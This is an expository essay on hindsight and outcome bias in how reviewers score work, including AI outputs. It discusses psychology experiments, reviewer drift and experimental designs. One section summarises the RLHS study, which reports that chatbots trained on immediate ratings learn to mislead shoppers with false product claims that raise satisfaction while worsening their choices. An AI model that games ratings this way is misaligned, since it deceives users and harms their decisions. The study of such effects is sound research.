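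Hedden defines "hindsight bias" as being more confident that the earlier evidence supported a conclusion when one knows that the conclusion is true. His definition does not require the increase in confidence to be excessive. Most psychologists use the term only for overestimation. In their sense of the term, his claim is that many of the changes they have recorded are not hindsight bias.

His first argument resembles Wittlin's. People who judge a decision later seldom have all the evidence the decision-maker had. In a study of a train derailment, mock jurors received expert testimony and an official declaration that the track was hazardous, but a long-serving railway employee would have known things that no briefing could convey. Because evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, jurors who learn that the train derailed have some reason to think that the evidence they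 didn't see pointed to a derailment.

The second argument applies even when the reviewer has all the evidence, because she may be unsure what it supports. Hedden imagines someone who is analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer but has forgotten how to write one step of the formula. One version of the formula gives a 0.999 probability of cancer after exposure, and the other gives 0.001. The person can't tell which is right, so is 50% confident that an exposed patient will get the cancer. If the patient does get it, the first version is almost certainly correct, and the person now has a better idea of what the original data showed.

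Aaron Bronfman reaches a similar conclusion in an undated draft, *Rationality in Hindsight*. He treats a claim about what it was rational to expect as a testable hypothesis. If good reasoning from the evidence tends to produce true predictions, a failed prediction is some evidence that the reasoning was not good. Bronfman considers the objection that it is unfair to criticise people for not knowing what they could not have known. But the result can be evidence about the quality of the reasoning without becoming the standard for judging it. A radiologist might take the biopsy result as a reason to suspect that the X-ray was more worrying than she thought, and still grade the AI system only on how it read the X-ray.

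One objection to Hedden is that a perfectly rational person would already know what the evidence supported. He doubts this, but adds that even if it were true, it would do little to support the usual view of hindsight bias. People who are unsure what their evidence supports would still be right to learn from the result, and their only failing would be that they are not perfect reasoners.

His second argument could explain some of what Fischhoff found. Fischhoff's participants had only a short passage to go on, so they could reasonably have been unsure how strongly it supported any of the four endings. A reader might think the passage makes one ending either 9% or 41% likely and, unable to choose, answer 25%. If she then learns that this ending happened, 41% becomes the more credible figure, and her estimate should rise to about 35%. That rise of about 10 points is close to the average of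 10.8 in Fischhoff's first experiments. But if she had been torn between 20% and 30%, her estimate should have risen only to 26%. We can't tell from the published averages how unsure the participants were, so we can't tell how much of the rise was justified. The fact that some of the endings were false doesn't settle this, because a reader who believed a false ending had the same reason to revise her estimate.

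Hedden calls his defence partial, because people may change their minds more than the result warrants, or do so to protect their self-esteem. He also warns that measures against hindsight bias, such as keeping results from jurors or asking them to think of reasons for the opposite outcome, could make judgements less accurate. Whether they do depends on the size of the error they correct. If the engineer isn't told that the repair failed, her figure stays at 0.70, when the justified figure is 0.44. If knowing of the failure would have lowered it to 0.20, the two errors are about equally large.

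### Replies to Hedden, and an extension to memory

Mikkel Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, reduces Hedden's case to two principles and argues that psychologists often already know them and use them to explain findings and design studies. He concludes that there is still ample evidence that both biases exist.

Hedden's first argument does not apply to Baron and Hershey's experiments, because the students in them knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known. His second argument could apply to the medical cases, where a student might still have been unsure whether that information justified an operation. It has little force for the roulette gambles, where the students had almost nothing to be unsure about. They still rated winning choices higher, so the gambles are better evidence of bias than the medical cases.

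Kevin Dorst, who has also worked with Hedden on what evidence shows about other evidence, extends the argument to people's memories of their own opinions. In *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, he points out that people seldom know exactly how confident they were. If they trust their judgement, learning that an event happened is a reason to think that they had expected it. Write *P(e)* for a person's earlier probability for an event *e*, and *E* for her estimate of that probability. Dorst proves that

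E[P(e) | e] > E[P(e)] if and only if P(e) and the truth of e have positive covariance.

Her estimate of how confident she was should rise when she learns that the event happened, as long as she thinks she tends to be more confident of things that turn out to be true. Dorst says people should not revise their estimate if they know exactly what their earlier probability was, or if they don't trust their earlier judgement. He adds that people who are right to revise it may still revise it too much.

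A commenter on *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* objected that people who remember their forecasts in this way will systematically overrate their own accuracy. Dorst answered that the result is a theorem, so a critic has to reject one of its assumptions. Both can be right. Someone with no record of a forecast may reasonably use the outcome to estimate it, but measuring a forecaster's accuracy requires the forecast as first written down. Likewise, a radiologist who recorded an 8 has no reason to let the biopsy change her view of what she wrote.

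Some changes in judgement may also depend on which question people think they are answering. In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the outcome initially gave it an average probability of 58.85%. When the experimenters asked the same people to judge as if they did not know the outcome, the average fell to 49.22%.

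### What the reviewer could already see

Which of the two views applies depends on whether the reviewer could already see everything the result reveals about the output's quality. If she could, the result gives her no reason to change an ex ante score; otherwise some change is justified, and only any change beyond that is bias. Hedden's second argument implies that seeing has to include understanding, since a reviewer can have every page in front of her and still not know what conclusions the pages support.

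A short mathematical proof comes close to meeting the condition. Suppose an AI system writes a ten-line proof, a mathematician checks every line, and she later hears that a journal has rejected it. The rejection should not affect her score for validity, because validity depends only on the ten lines. A counterexample to the theorem, by contrast, would show that she had missed an error, because a valid proof cannot have a false conclusion. But she could then find the faulty line and base the new score on that.

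A long run by an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by taking many actions on its own, is at the other extreme. Suppose an agent spends several hours moving a company's customer database to a new server and leaves a log of 2,000 steps. An engineer reads 100 of them, finds nothing wrong and gives the run an 8. The next day, some customer records are missing. It is now more likely that the agent skipped a backup in one of the 1,900 steps she did not read, so she should not keep the score at 8 just because the 100 steps she read still look good.

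The loss also gives her a reason to read more of the log. If she finds that the agent skipped the backup, she should lower the score for that mistake but not take off more points because records were lost. If she reads all 2,000 steps and learns that a faulty disk destroyed the records, the score should return to about 8. To score fairly, she would have to search successful runs just as thoroughly, since an agent may skip a backup many times before anyone loses data.

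Most reviews lie between these extremes. A diagnosis may fit on one page, but the radiologist may be unsure what the X-ray supported. A research idea may take only a minute to read, but its quality may depend on whether an untested assumption is reasonable. The length of an output is therefore only a rough guide to how much a reviewer can learn from its result.

### Training AI systems on simulated results

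Some AI researchers deliberately show raters the results because they distrust scores given without them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train AI systems, people rate outputs and the system learns to produce outputs that earn higher ratings. People usually give these ratings immediately. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that immediate ratings reward a system for making users too optimistic. For example, a shopper may be delighted with a chatbot's television recommendation and find out only at home that the television lacks the resolution she asked for.

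Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, adds a step before the rating. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and chooses a product or decides to buy nothing. A language model then simulates what happens next, such as whether the product meets the customer's requirement. The evaluator compares two such interactions in light of these consequences. Liang and colleagues argue that this helps even if the simulation contains errors, because the chatbot cannot influence the simulation by exaggerating.

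The tests covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses, with 10,000 training comparisons per task. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see a table of product features that was hidden from the customer. When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their choices fell.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The researchers also measured the value of each choice. Buying nothing counted as 0 and buying an unsuitable product as −1. A suitable product counted as up to 1, and less if a cheaper one would also have met the requirement.

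| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score shift | −1.09 | +0.02 |
| Value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Participants first rated the two chatbots almost the same, although one led people to much worse choices. At least part of the 1.09-point drop was justified, because the result exposed false claims that participants had been unable to check. A persuasive output can inflate a pre-context score, so that score is not necessarily a neutral baseline.

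The experiment does not show that the whole fall was justified. The only participants who rated a chatbot twice without learning a result were those who had chosen to buy nothing. They were not randomly assigned to that group, so they cannot serve as a control for the buyers. Participants also rated their satisfaction, which could have fallen because they were disappointed with the product as well as with the advice. The training feedback came from a language model used in place of human raters. Luck also played little part in the task, because a chatbot that knew the features could usually have given correct advice, whereas good advice in medicine or investment often ends badly. Training on thousands of cases can average out some of that luck, which a reviewer with a single case cannot do. Liang and colleagues expect that complex decisions with many stages will need simulations that adapt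 to the situation.

### Scoring research ideas by later publications

Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, goes further and makes later events the score itself. The framework takes research ideas generated from literature published before June 2023 and compares them with 27,589 papers on AI and machine learning that appeared from then until December 2025. A program finds the 20 papers most similar to each idea and keeps those above a set level of similarity. Each remaining paper *p* receives an impact score

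h(p) = 0.6 × c(p) + 0.4 × v(p),

where *c(p)* is its citation count on a scale from 0 to 1, and *v(p)* is 1 if a leading conference accepted it and 0 otherwise. The idea receives the score of its highest-scoring match, or zero if nothing matches.

Jiang generated 200 ideas with the same language model. For half, the model started from an existing paper and could look up related work, and for the other half it received only a topic. The ideas based on literature averaged 0.297, compared with 0.119 for the others, and 81% of them matched at least one later paper, compared with 42%. A language model used as a judge gave the two groups almost the same average score for overall quality (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10). Among the ideas based on literature, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower on later impact (a rank correlation of −0.29).

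Jiang concludes that the judge overvalues ideas that merely sound novel. The scoring method could also explain the result, because ideas score higher when they resemble what other researchers later published. An original idea that nobody pursued scores zero, however good it was, and so does an idea too vague to become a paper. Jiang acknowledges this "conformity bias", and also that an idea may score zero only because nobody pursued it within 30 months or because the matching paper was missing from the collection. A negative correlation with novelty is roughly what one would expect from this measure even if the judge rated novelty perfectly.

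The scores may also reflect conference acceptance more than influence. The median idea based on literature scored 0.403, most likely 0.4 for matching a paper at a leading conference and almost nothing for citations. The gap between the two groups also depends on the similarity threshold. Ideas based on literature scored 1.1 times as high as the others at the loosest threshold for which Jiang gives a ratio, and 3.8 times as high at the strictest.

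The model's training data ran to December 2023, six months after the cutoff for the literature. Jiang describes this gap as a safety margin, but it means the model could have seen some of the "future" papers during training. Both groups of ideas came from the same model, so this could distort the absolute scores more than the comparison between the groups.

In the shopping study, the result showed whether a chatbot's claim about a product was true. A later publication is weaker evidence about a research idea, because it also depends on which projects other researchers chose and could fund. How much a match should raise an idea's score depends on how often good ideas and poor ideas each match later publications, and Jiang's experiment provides neither figure.

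## Experimental designs that isolate the effect of context

Before judging whether a change in score was justified, researchers need to know that learning the result caused it. Psychologists have two standard designs for measuring how knowing a result changes people's judgements. Both deal mainly with estimates, such as probabilities and quantities, so researchers have to adapt them for quality scores.

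### The memory design

In the memory design, people make a judgement, learn the right answer and then try to recall their first judgement. Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, describe someone who guesses that a piano has 50 keys, learns that it has 88 and then recalls guessing 80.

A common index expresses this movement as a share of the distance between the first answer and the right one. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* uses a definition from a 1988 paper by Wolfgang Hell and colleagues:

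hindsight index = 100 × (first answer − recalled answer) / (first answer − correct answer)

The piano guess gives 100 × (50 − 80) / (50 − 88), or about 79%. The index is 0 for someone who recalls their first answer exactly and 100 for someone who recalls the correct answer as their own. A negative index means the recalled answer moved away from the correct one. The index is undefined if the first answer was correct, and it can be misleadingly large if the first answer was close. For example, a person who guessed 87 keys and recalls guessing 89 scores 200.

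The index can show how well a radiologist remembers a probability. Suppose she gave a tumour a 10% chance, the biopsy then finds one (counted as 100%), and she recalls having said 40%. Her index is 33. The same formula doesn't work for her score of 8 out of 10, because the biopsy doesn't reveal the correct score.

A recalled answer can also move towards the truth by chance. Someone who made a wild guess and has forgotten it will probably guess more sensibly the second time, even without learning the answer. Researchers therefore include control questions whose answers they withhold. Pohl, Bayen and colleagues (2018), in *Age Differences in Processes Underlying Hindsight Bias*, asked 278 people aged 8 to 82 to answer 48 numerical questions, such as how many months an elephant's pregnancy lasts. After 25 minutes, participants tried to recall their answers, and this time they were shown the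 correct answers to two thirds of the questions.

On the control questions, participants' misremembered answers hardly moved towards the truth (an average of 0.012 on a standardised scale). Misremembered answers moved by 0.188 when the experimenter read out the correct answer, and by 0.276 when it also appeared on the questionnaire and on a screen. A biopsy report that stays open beside the score sheet may likewise influence a radiologist more than one they have read and closed, so an experiment has to show the report in the same way to all reviewers.

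Participants recalled about half of their answers exactly. Pohl and colleagues left those answers out when they calculated the movement, because an average over all answers mixes forgetting with bias. For example, two groups' recalled answers might both move 30% of the way to the truth when they forget the originals. If one group forgets every answer and the other forgets half, their average indices are 30 and 15, even though the groups are equally biased when they forget.

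Pohl and colleagues used a statistical model to separate three ways that learning the right answer could affect people's recall of their first answer. The right answer could make the first answer harder to retrieve, it could distort the guess that replaces a forgotten answer, or people could mistake it for their own first answer. Earlier studies had traced nearly all the bias in young adults to distorted guesses.

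The memory design therefore detects little bias in people who remember their original answers, even if they now think the result was obvious. It also can't show whether a radiologist who remembers giving a report an 8 would still give it that score.

### The hypothetical design

In the hypothetical design, people learn the result first and then answer as they would have without it, or as someone else who did not know it would. The researchers compare these answers with those of people who did not know the result. Fischhoff used this design when he told students to answer as if they had not read the ending. Participants have no earlier answer to remember, so the design suits reviewers who never recorded a first score.

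This design measures only the difference between groups, not how much any one reviewer changed. It also tests whether people can set a result aside when asked. Ordinary reviewers seldom receive that instruction, so the result may influence them more than it influences the participants.

Researchers also have to decide whether to explain the result when they reveal it. Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Yopchick and Kim in which participants read about a fictional battle between the Hutu and the Tutsi. Some learned that the Hutu had won and read either a relevant fact, such as that the Hutu had better discipline, or an irrelevant one, such as that they had begun by marching west. The participants then estimated how likely each side's victory would seem to someone who did not know the result. They overestimated the chance of a Hutu victory only if they had read the relevant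 fact. When the side with worse discipline won, the bias reversed. If reviewers receive a result along with an explanation of it, researchers cannot tell which of them changed the scores unless another group receives the result alone.

Researchers can make within-participant and between-group comparisons with the same people. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* used three successive judgements of each scenario and found hindsight bias in both comparisons. Participants in such experiments estimate how likely something was, so to detect outcome bias, researchers also need to ask how good a piece of work was.

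### Comparison groups for a change of score

The simplest way to adapt these designs is to have reviewers score an output, learn the result and score it again, but the difference between the scores is easy to misread. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, the researchers planned to measure hindsight bias by comparing people's confidence before a task with the confidence they later recalled. They then realised that this would show only whether people remembered being more or less confident, not whether their memories had moved towards their actual performance.

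Hindsight bias can cancel out when score changes are averaged. If reviewers raise the score of every successful output by one point and lower the score of every failed one by one point, and there are equal numbers of each, the average change is zero. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* avoids this by multiplying each change in recalled confidence by a number that depends on whether the person's answer was right, so that a change in the direction of the feedback always counts as positive.

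This correction still leaves drift, the change in scores that would have happened without the context. Researchers can measure drift and several other influences by randomly assigning reviewers to groups that all score the same outputs.

| Group | Gives a first score? | What reviewers then learn | Gives a later score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told success | Yes | The output succeeded | Yes |
| Told failure | Yes | The output failed | Yes |
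| Re-rating control | Yes | Nothing about the result | Yes |
| Post-only, told success | No | The output succeeded | Yes |
| Post-only, told failure | No | The output failed | Yes |

This design combines parts of published ones and is not an established protocol. The post-only groups resemble the participants who learned an outcome in the experiments by Plaum and colleagues and by Aiyer and colleagues, where participants rated each case only once. The re-rating control comes from an experiment on grant reviewers.

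Three comparisons separate the influences on a score:

- outcome effect = mean shift when told success − mean shift when told failure
- context effect = mean shift with context − mean shift in the re-rating control
- anchoring on the first score = post-only mean − post-context mean, for reviewers who learned the same result

The outcome effect measures how much reviewers' scores depend on which result they learn. Drift affects the reviewers who learn of a success and those who learn of a failure about equally, so it cancels out when the two groups are compared. But this comparison alone can't show whether success raised the scores, failure lowered them, or both, which was also the problem with the Rotterdam supervisors. The context effect distinguishes these possibilities by comparing each group with reviewers who learned neither result.

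Anchoring is the influence of an earlier number on a later judgement. A reviewer who has written down a 6 may be reluctant to change it to a 3, because that would suggest she was careless the first time. Outside experiments, most reviewers never record a score before seeing the result, so the post-only groups are a better guide to how the result affects an ordinary review.

### Randomised scores from "other reviewers"

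In 2017, Harvard Medical School invited short proposals for using computation to solve health problems. For the experiment in *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to review the 47 entries. Reviewers gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 8. In 393 reviews, they then saw an invented range of scores, such as 2–5, attributed to "other reviewers". The whole range lay either above or below the reviewer's own score, and the researchers chose which at random if that score was from 3 to 6. In the other 30 reviews, the reviewers saw only their own scores again. All reviewers could then revise their scores.

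Reviewers changed their score in 47.1% of the reviews with invented scores and in none of the control reviews. All but one of the changes were towards the invented scores, and 87% were by a single point. Bernstein and colleagues distinguish how often a judgement shifts from how far it shifts. This matters here because hardly any reviewer moved by the average of about half a point. About half kept their original score, and most of the others changed it by one point. Small changes can still matter in a close competition. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculated that only about a third of the winners would have kept their place if the revised scores had counted.

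Reviewers in the control group changed none of their 30 reviews, so the chance to revise probably doesn't explain the score changes in the other groups by itself. But with only 30 reviews, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 10%. The control reviewers also saw their scores moments after giving them and could leave them as they were. Reviewers who score an output again a week later, with their first score hidden, would probably change their scores more. A re-rating control therefore has to use the same procedure as the other groups, including the delay and whether reviewers can see their first scores.

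Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, combined these data with a second experiment, in which 92 reviewers judged 50 proposals on the human microbiome. On average, reviewers lowered their score by 0.73 points after seeing lower scores and raised it by 0.46 points after seeing higher ones. The difference between the two shifts, calculated like an outcome effect, is about 1.2 points.

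Lane and colleagues concluded that criticism influences reviewers more than praise, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that reviewers respond to other scores at all. A reviewer who gives the top score can't be shown a higher one, so whether the invented scores were higher or lower depended partly on the reviewer's own score. Among reviewers with middling first scores, who could be shown either, the simplest analysis gives a fall of 0.63 points after seeing lower scores and a rise of 0.56 after seeing higher ones, relative to reviewers who saw scores close to their own. When Lane and colleagues also adjusted for the exact first score and for characteristics of the reviewers, the figures were 0.66 and 0.50. Studies of how reviewers score AI outputs will have the same problem at the ends of the scale, since an output first scored 9 out of 10 has little room to rise.

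In the second experiment, reviewers also explained their decisions. One reviewer, who had given a proposal a 5, lowered the score to 3 after seeing scores of 1–3, and objected that the applicants had not explained how they would deal with a factor that could distort their results. The objection may be sound, although the scores that prompted it were invented. Similarly, if a reviewer finds a real flaw after learning that an AI system's plan failed, a false report of failure might have led her to the same flaw, so finding it doesn't show that the failure was informative.

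The reviewers who changed their scores were not necessarily biased either, because they believed that the other scores came from experts. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues point out in an earlier draft, *Gender, Status, and Openness to Being Wrong*, that someone who learns of one other opinion, as reliable as her own, should move halfway towards it. Most reviewers moved less than that. Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’* (2019) reports Misha Teplitskiy's view that taking other opinions into account is generally good. He was concerned that some groups of reviewers did so more than others with similar expertise. Women, for example, changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men. The experiment shows that the invented scores caused the changes, but showing that any change was too large would require a separate standard.

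### False results and matched outputs

Researchers who want to compare reviewers told that an output succeeded with reviewers told that the same output failed usually have to give one group a false result. This is harmless with invented cases, because they have no true result. But a false result for a real AI output could do damage if anybody acted on it.

Teplitskiy and colleagues based the awards only on the first scores, so the deception could not cost an applicant any money. A hospital that tests its radiologists this way should likewise keep the later scores out of decisions about patients, staff and purchases. It should also keep the false biopsy result out of the patient's record and tell the radiologists the truth once they have finished. An ethics committee should approve the plan beforehand. Radiologists can also agree in advance to a study in which some information may be false,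 without learning which.

That warning could weaken the experiment. According to Bernstein and colleagues, hindsight bias disappears when researchers discredit the supposedly correct answer. Radiologists who suspect a trick may therefore respond less to a false result than they would to a genuine biopsy report. Even without a warning, they may become suspicious if the result doesn't fit the X-ray, and they may be able to look it up. Researchers can ask them afterwards whether they believed the result, but shouldn't simply drop those who didn't. If more radiologists disbelieve a failure than a success, dropping them would make the two groups no longer comparable. Reviewers whose company repeatedly deceives them may also stop trusting its real incident reports.

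Researchers can use matched outputs to avoid deceiving reviewers about outcomes. Suppose an AI system wrote reports on two similar X-rays, giving pneumonia an 85% probability in each, and reviewers who did not know the results scored both reports 8. One patient had pneumonia and the other had a tumour. Researchers can tell reviewers the actual diagnosis for either report, ask them to score it again, and compare the changes in score.

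However, no match is perfect. The report on the patient with the tumour is more likely to contain a flaw that the first reviewers missed, so a larger fall in its score may partly reflect its quality. It helps to add a re-rating control, in which other reviewers score each report twice without learning the results. If their score for the tumour patient's report also falls, the result did not cause that fall. Subtracting it from the fall among reviewers who learned the result removes the effect of flaws that people notice on a second reading, but not of flaws they would notice only once they knew the result.

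The same output can sometimes lead to different results, so researchers can show each group of reviewers a different result without inventing any. For example, a plan for a warehouse robot might succeed in 12 of 20 simulated runs and fail in the other 8. One group could watch a successful run and another a failed one. The researchers should make clear that each group is seeing a single run, or the reviewers may assume it is typical.

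Researchers can also wait for a real event to supply the outcome. In *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes*, athletes predicted the winner of a match an hour before it began and recalled their predictions once they knew the score. This design is simple and requires no deception, but researchers cannot randomly assign who learns of a success. The winners and losers of a match may differ in ways besides the outcome, as may the successes and failures of an AI system.

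### When memories and fresh judgements disagree

The size and even the direction of the effect can depend on what reviewers judge. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, Groß and Bayen (2021) asked 46 younger and 45 older adults to imagine themselves in 16 everyday situations, such as a dentist's appointment. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated how well they expected each situation to turn out, how foreseeable the outcome was, and how far circumstances had already determined it (inevitability). They then heard all 16 situations again, half with a good ending and half with a bad one. The situations that ended well for about half of the participants ended badly for the rest. After each ending, participants recalled their original expectation and rated foreseeability and inevitability again.

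The expectations participants recalled had moved an average of 7.2 points towards the ending, but their ratings of foreseeability fell by 12.6 points and their ratings of inevitability by 8.5. Groß and Bayen would have found hindsight bias if they had tested only memory, and the reverse if they had asked only for new ratings.

Surprise may be part of the explanation. Participants mostly expected things to go well, averaging 69 out of 100, and heard no reasons for the endings. Both ratings fell further after bad endings than after good ones. Someone who had been fairly sure of a good outcome and then heard of a bad one had good reason to say she hadn't foreseen it. Groß and Bayen also consider whether people call a bad outcome unforeseeable to avoid blame. Reviewers have less reason to do this when judging an AI system's work than when judging their own, but a radiologist who approved the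 system's report before the biopsy might still want to say that nobody could have known.

Every situation had an ending the second time, so some of the fall in ratings may have come from answering the same questions twice. Groß and Bayen recommend that future studies include situations without endings to control for re-rating. The difference between good and bad endings is more reliable because participants answered twice in both cases.

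The older participants' memories moved further towards the endings than the younger ones' did, but the two groups' other ratings changed by similar amounts. Groß and Bayen link this to differences in memory, since only one of the tasks required memory. Asking reviewers to recall their first scores may therefore measure their memory more than their judgement of an AI system. Researchers can include the recall question, but they should report the answers separately and hide the first scores until reviewers have answered.

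### Asking about "now" and "then"

After reviewers learn the result, they can answer two questions about quality: "How good is it, given what you know now?" and "How good was it, given what was available then?" For the first, they can use the result in any way they think relevant. For the second, they judge ex ante quality, much as people in a hypothetical design answer as if they did not know the ending. Before reviewers see the context, one question about quality is enough, because they have no later information to set aside.

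With only the first question, a reviewer who thinks a plan was sensible but turned out badly can't record both opinions. With only the second, the researchers can't tell whether she ignored the failure or never took it in. Asking both also makes a reviewer less likely to answer a different question when she gives her second score, as the radiologist who went from 8 to 5 may have done.

The table gives invented mean scores from an experiment on one set of outputs. It leaves out the post-only group that learned of a success.

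| Group | First score | Later score for "now" | Later score for "then" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told failure | 6.0 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Told success | 6.0 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Re-rating control | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Post-only, told failure | None | 3.7 | 4.8 |

Reviewers who learned of a failure lowered their scores by 1.8 points for "now" and 0.9 for "then". The control group, which received no news, raised its scores by 0.2. Without that news, the scores of reviewers who learned of a failure would presumably have risen by 0.2 as well, so their corrected shifts are −1.8 − 0.2 = −2.0 and −0.9 − 0.2 = −1.1. For reviewers who learned of a success, the corrected shifts are +0.7 and +0.3.

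The outcome effect is 2.7 points for "now" (0.9 − (−1.8)) and 1.4 points for "then" (0.5 − (−0.9)). In both cases, failure accounts for more of the effect than success does.

The post-only group gave an average of 3.7 for "now", half a point below the 4.2 from reviewers who had already given a first score. Scoring twice raised scores by 0.2 in the control group, so anchoring on the first score seems to have raised the second by only about 0.3 points. An experiment without a post-only group would slightly underestimate how harshly ordinary reviewers treat a failure.

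Seeing the two questions together suggests to reviewers that the answers ought to differ, and some may lower only one score because they think the researchers expect it. Researchers can vary the order, or give each question to a different half of the reviewers and check whether the averages stay the same. The control group should also answer both questions. Its members have learned nothing new, so a gap between their answers would have to come from the wording.

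### What the −1.1 can prove

If reviewers were randomly assigned to learn of a failure, and the groups were large enough, the corrected shift of −1.1 shows that the news lowered their opinion of how good the outputs had been at the time. Drift cannot explain the shift. Reviewers were asked to consider only what was available at the time, so if they understood the question, a change from judging ex ante quality to judging correctness cannot explain it either.

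The 1.1 points may not all be bias, because a failure can be evidence of ex ante quality. For reviewers like the engineer in the pump example, whose score should have fallen by about 1.3 points, a fall of 1.1 would be slightly too small. For reviewers who could already see everything the failure revealed about quality, all 1.1 points would be bias.

Using false results does not remove this difficulty. A failure that researchers assign by chance contains no information about the output, so on average it makes the scores less accurate. But reviewers don't know the failure was assigned by chance, and someone who believes a false report may reason well from it. To rule out reasonable inference, researchers have to tell reviewers how the result came about, as Baron and Hershey did with the roulette wheel.

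The shifts would be more informative if reviewers were also asked, before seeing the context, how likely the output was to succeed. Justified revisions should average to zero when each is weighted by the probability the reviewer gave to that result. In the example, scores for "then" rise by 0.3 after a success and fall by 1.1 after a failure, which average to zero if reviewers had given the outputs about a 79% chance of success. If they had said 50%, the weighted average would be −0.4, and justified revision could not account for all of the change. The weights must come from the reviewers' own forecasts, not from the share of failures that the researchers assigned.

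Biased reviewers could pass this test. If they reacted twice as strongly as they should to both results, the shifts would still balance.

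## How much scores change without any new context

Reviewers may also change a score when they have learned nothing new. Some or all of the radiologist's change from 8 to 5 after the biopsy may have been this kind of drift. To judge how likely this is, researchers need to know how much scores vary when people rate the same output twice with no new information in between.

### The Duke study

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested this with 63 active researchers at Duke University, 21 of them faculty members. Each researcher scored seven research ideas in each of two surveys, a median of 23 days apart. A language model had written six of the ideas in each survey. The seventh was a control idea, taken from other people's recent work in the researcher's field and put into the same format as the rest. It was identical in both surveys, but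 the researchers did not know that any idea would return. They rated each idea on eight dimensions, such as originality and clarity, and gave it a score from 0 to 10 for overall quality.

The control idea's overall score rose by an average of 0.44 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01 (P = 0.121), so the average drift may have been zero. Individual changes were much larger, with a standard deviation of about 2.24 points, but rises and falls partly cancelled out in the average.

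A few participants strongly affected the result. If one outlier is excluded, the average rise is 0.31 points. If three are excluded, it is 0.48 points and statistically significant (P = 0.036). Zhang and colleagues kept all 63 participants in their main analysis.

They could not explain why the scores changed. The idea's position in the survey, the quality of the ideas before it, the time of day, the gap between surveys and the researcher's seniority had no significant effect. The overall score closely followed the researcher's ratings on the eight dimensions, weighted by the importance they had given each one. But the same person gave all these ratings in one sitting, so this shows only that the overall score and the dimension ratings move together. The weight of each dimension in the overall score did not change significantly between surveys, which suggests that the researchers were still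 looking for the same qualities.

Another 24 people scored all seven of their ideas twice. Their scores rose by an average of 0.13 points (95% confidence interval −0.24 to 0.51), so familiarity with the survey probably does not raise scores much by itself. Both groups' intervals are too wide to show that the groups really differed.

### Reliability and the error in a single score

Test-retest reliability is how closely people's second scores match their first when nothing relevant has changed. Researchers often measure it with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences rather than from changes between occasions. Suppose a radiologist gives four reports 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a month later gives them 3, 3, 7 and 7. Her ICC is 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement, because the differences between the reports are much larger than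 the changes in her scores. If she had instead raised every score by two points, the ICC would be 0.77, because the version that Zhang and colleagues used counts a general rise as disagreement even if the reports stay in the same order.

The ICC for the overall quality of the control ideas was 0.586, which means about 59% of the variation in scores was stable. Without the one outlier, the ICC was 0.671. Even the lower figure may overstate how consistently the researchers judged quality, because each of them rescored only one idea. The stable part therefore includes differences between lenient and strict researchers as well as between good and poor ideas.

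The standard error of measurement is the typical size of the error in a single score, in points on the scale. In the Duke study it was 1.585. If a researcher's scores for an idea would average 6 over many fresh readings, about two thirds of them would lie between 4.4 and 7.6. A change of score contains the errors in two scores, so it varies more than either:

- standard deviation of a change = 1.585 × √2 ≈ 2.24
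- minimum detectable change = 1.96 × 2.24 ≈ 4.4

One person's score therefore has to change by more than about 4.4 points before we can be 95% confident that the change is more than inconsistency. The radiologist's score fell by only 3 points, from 8 to 5. If she were as inconsistent as the Duke researchers, she would have roughly a 10% chance of lowering her score that far without learning anything new. The biopsy may still have caused the drop, but we can't tell from one pair of scores. Across many reviewers, individual errors tend to cancel out, so a much smaller average shift can be convincing.

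Radiologists may well be more consistent than researchers judging untested ideas, since stability depends on the task. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label short texts, for example as offensive or not, and label them again two weeks later. The crowdworkers repeated their first label 74.2% of the time. Earlier annotators had disagreed about these texts, so ordinary texts would probably have given a higher figure. Abercrombie and colleagues also searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Two of those papers compared different intervals, and both found that people were less consistent after longer gaps. This supports giving a re-rating control group the same delay as the other groups.

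Annotators can also be consistent with themselves while disagreeing with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were. Their ratings were highly consistent when they saw the same pair again after a substantial delay and in the opposite order, but they agreed with one another much less.

### An AI system's gain, before and after correction

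Zhang and colleagues also used the control idea to check whether an AI system had improved. The system generated 100 ideas per participant, and an automated evaluator picked six for the first survey using preset weights for the eight dimensions. The team then adjusted the evaluator to match the human scores from that survey, and the adjusted evaluator picked six of the same 100 ideas for the second survey. On average, 2.78 of the six ideas appeared in both surveys.

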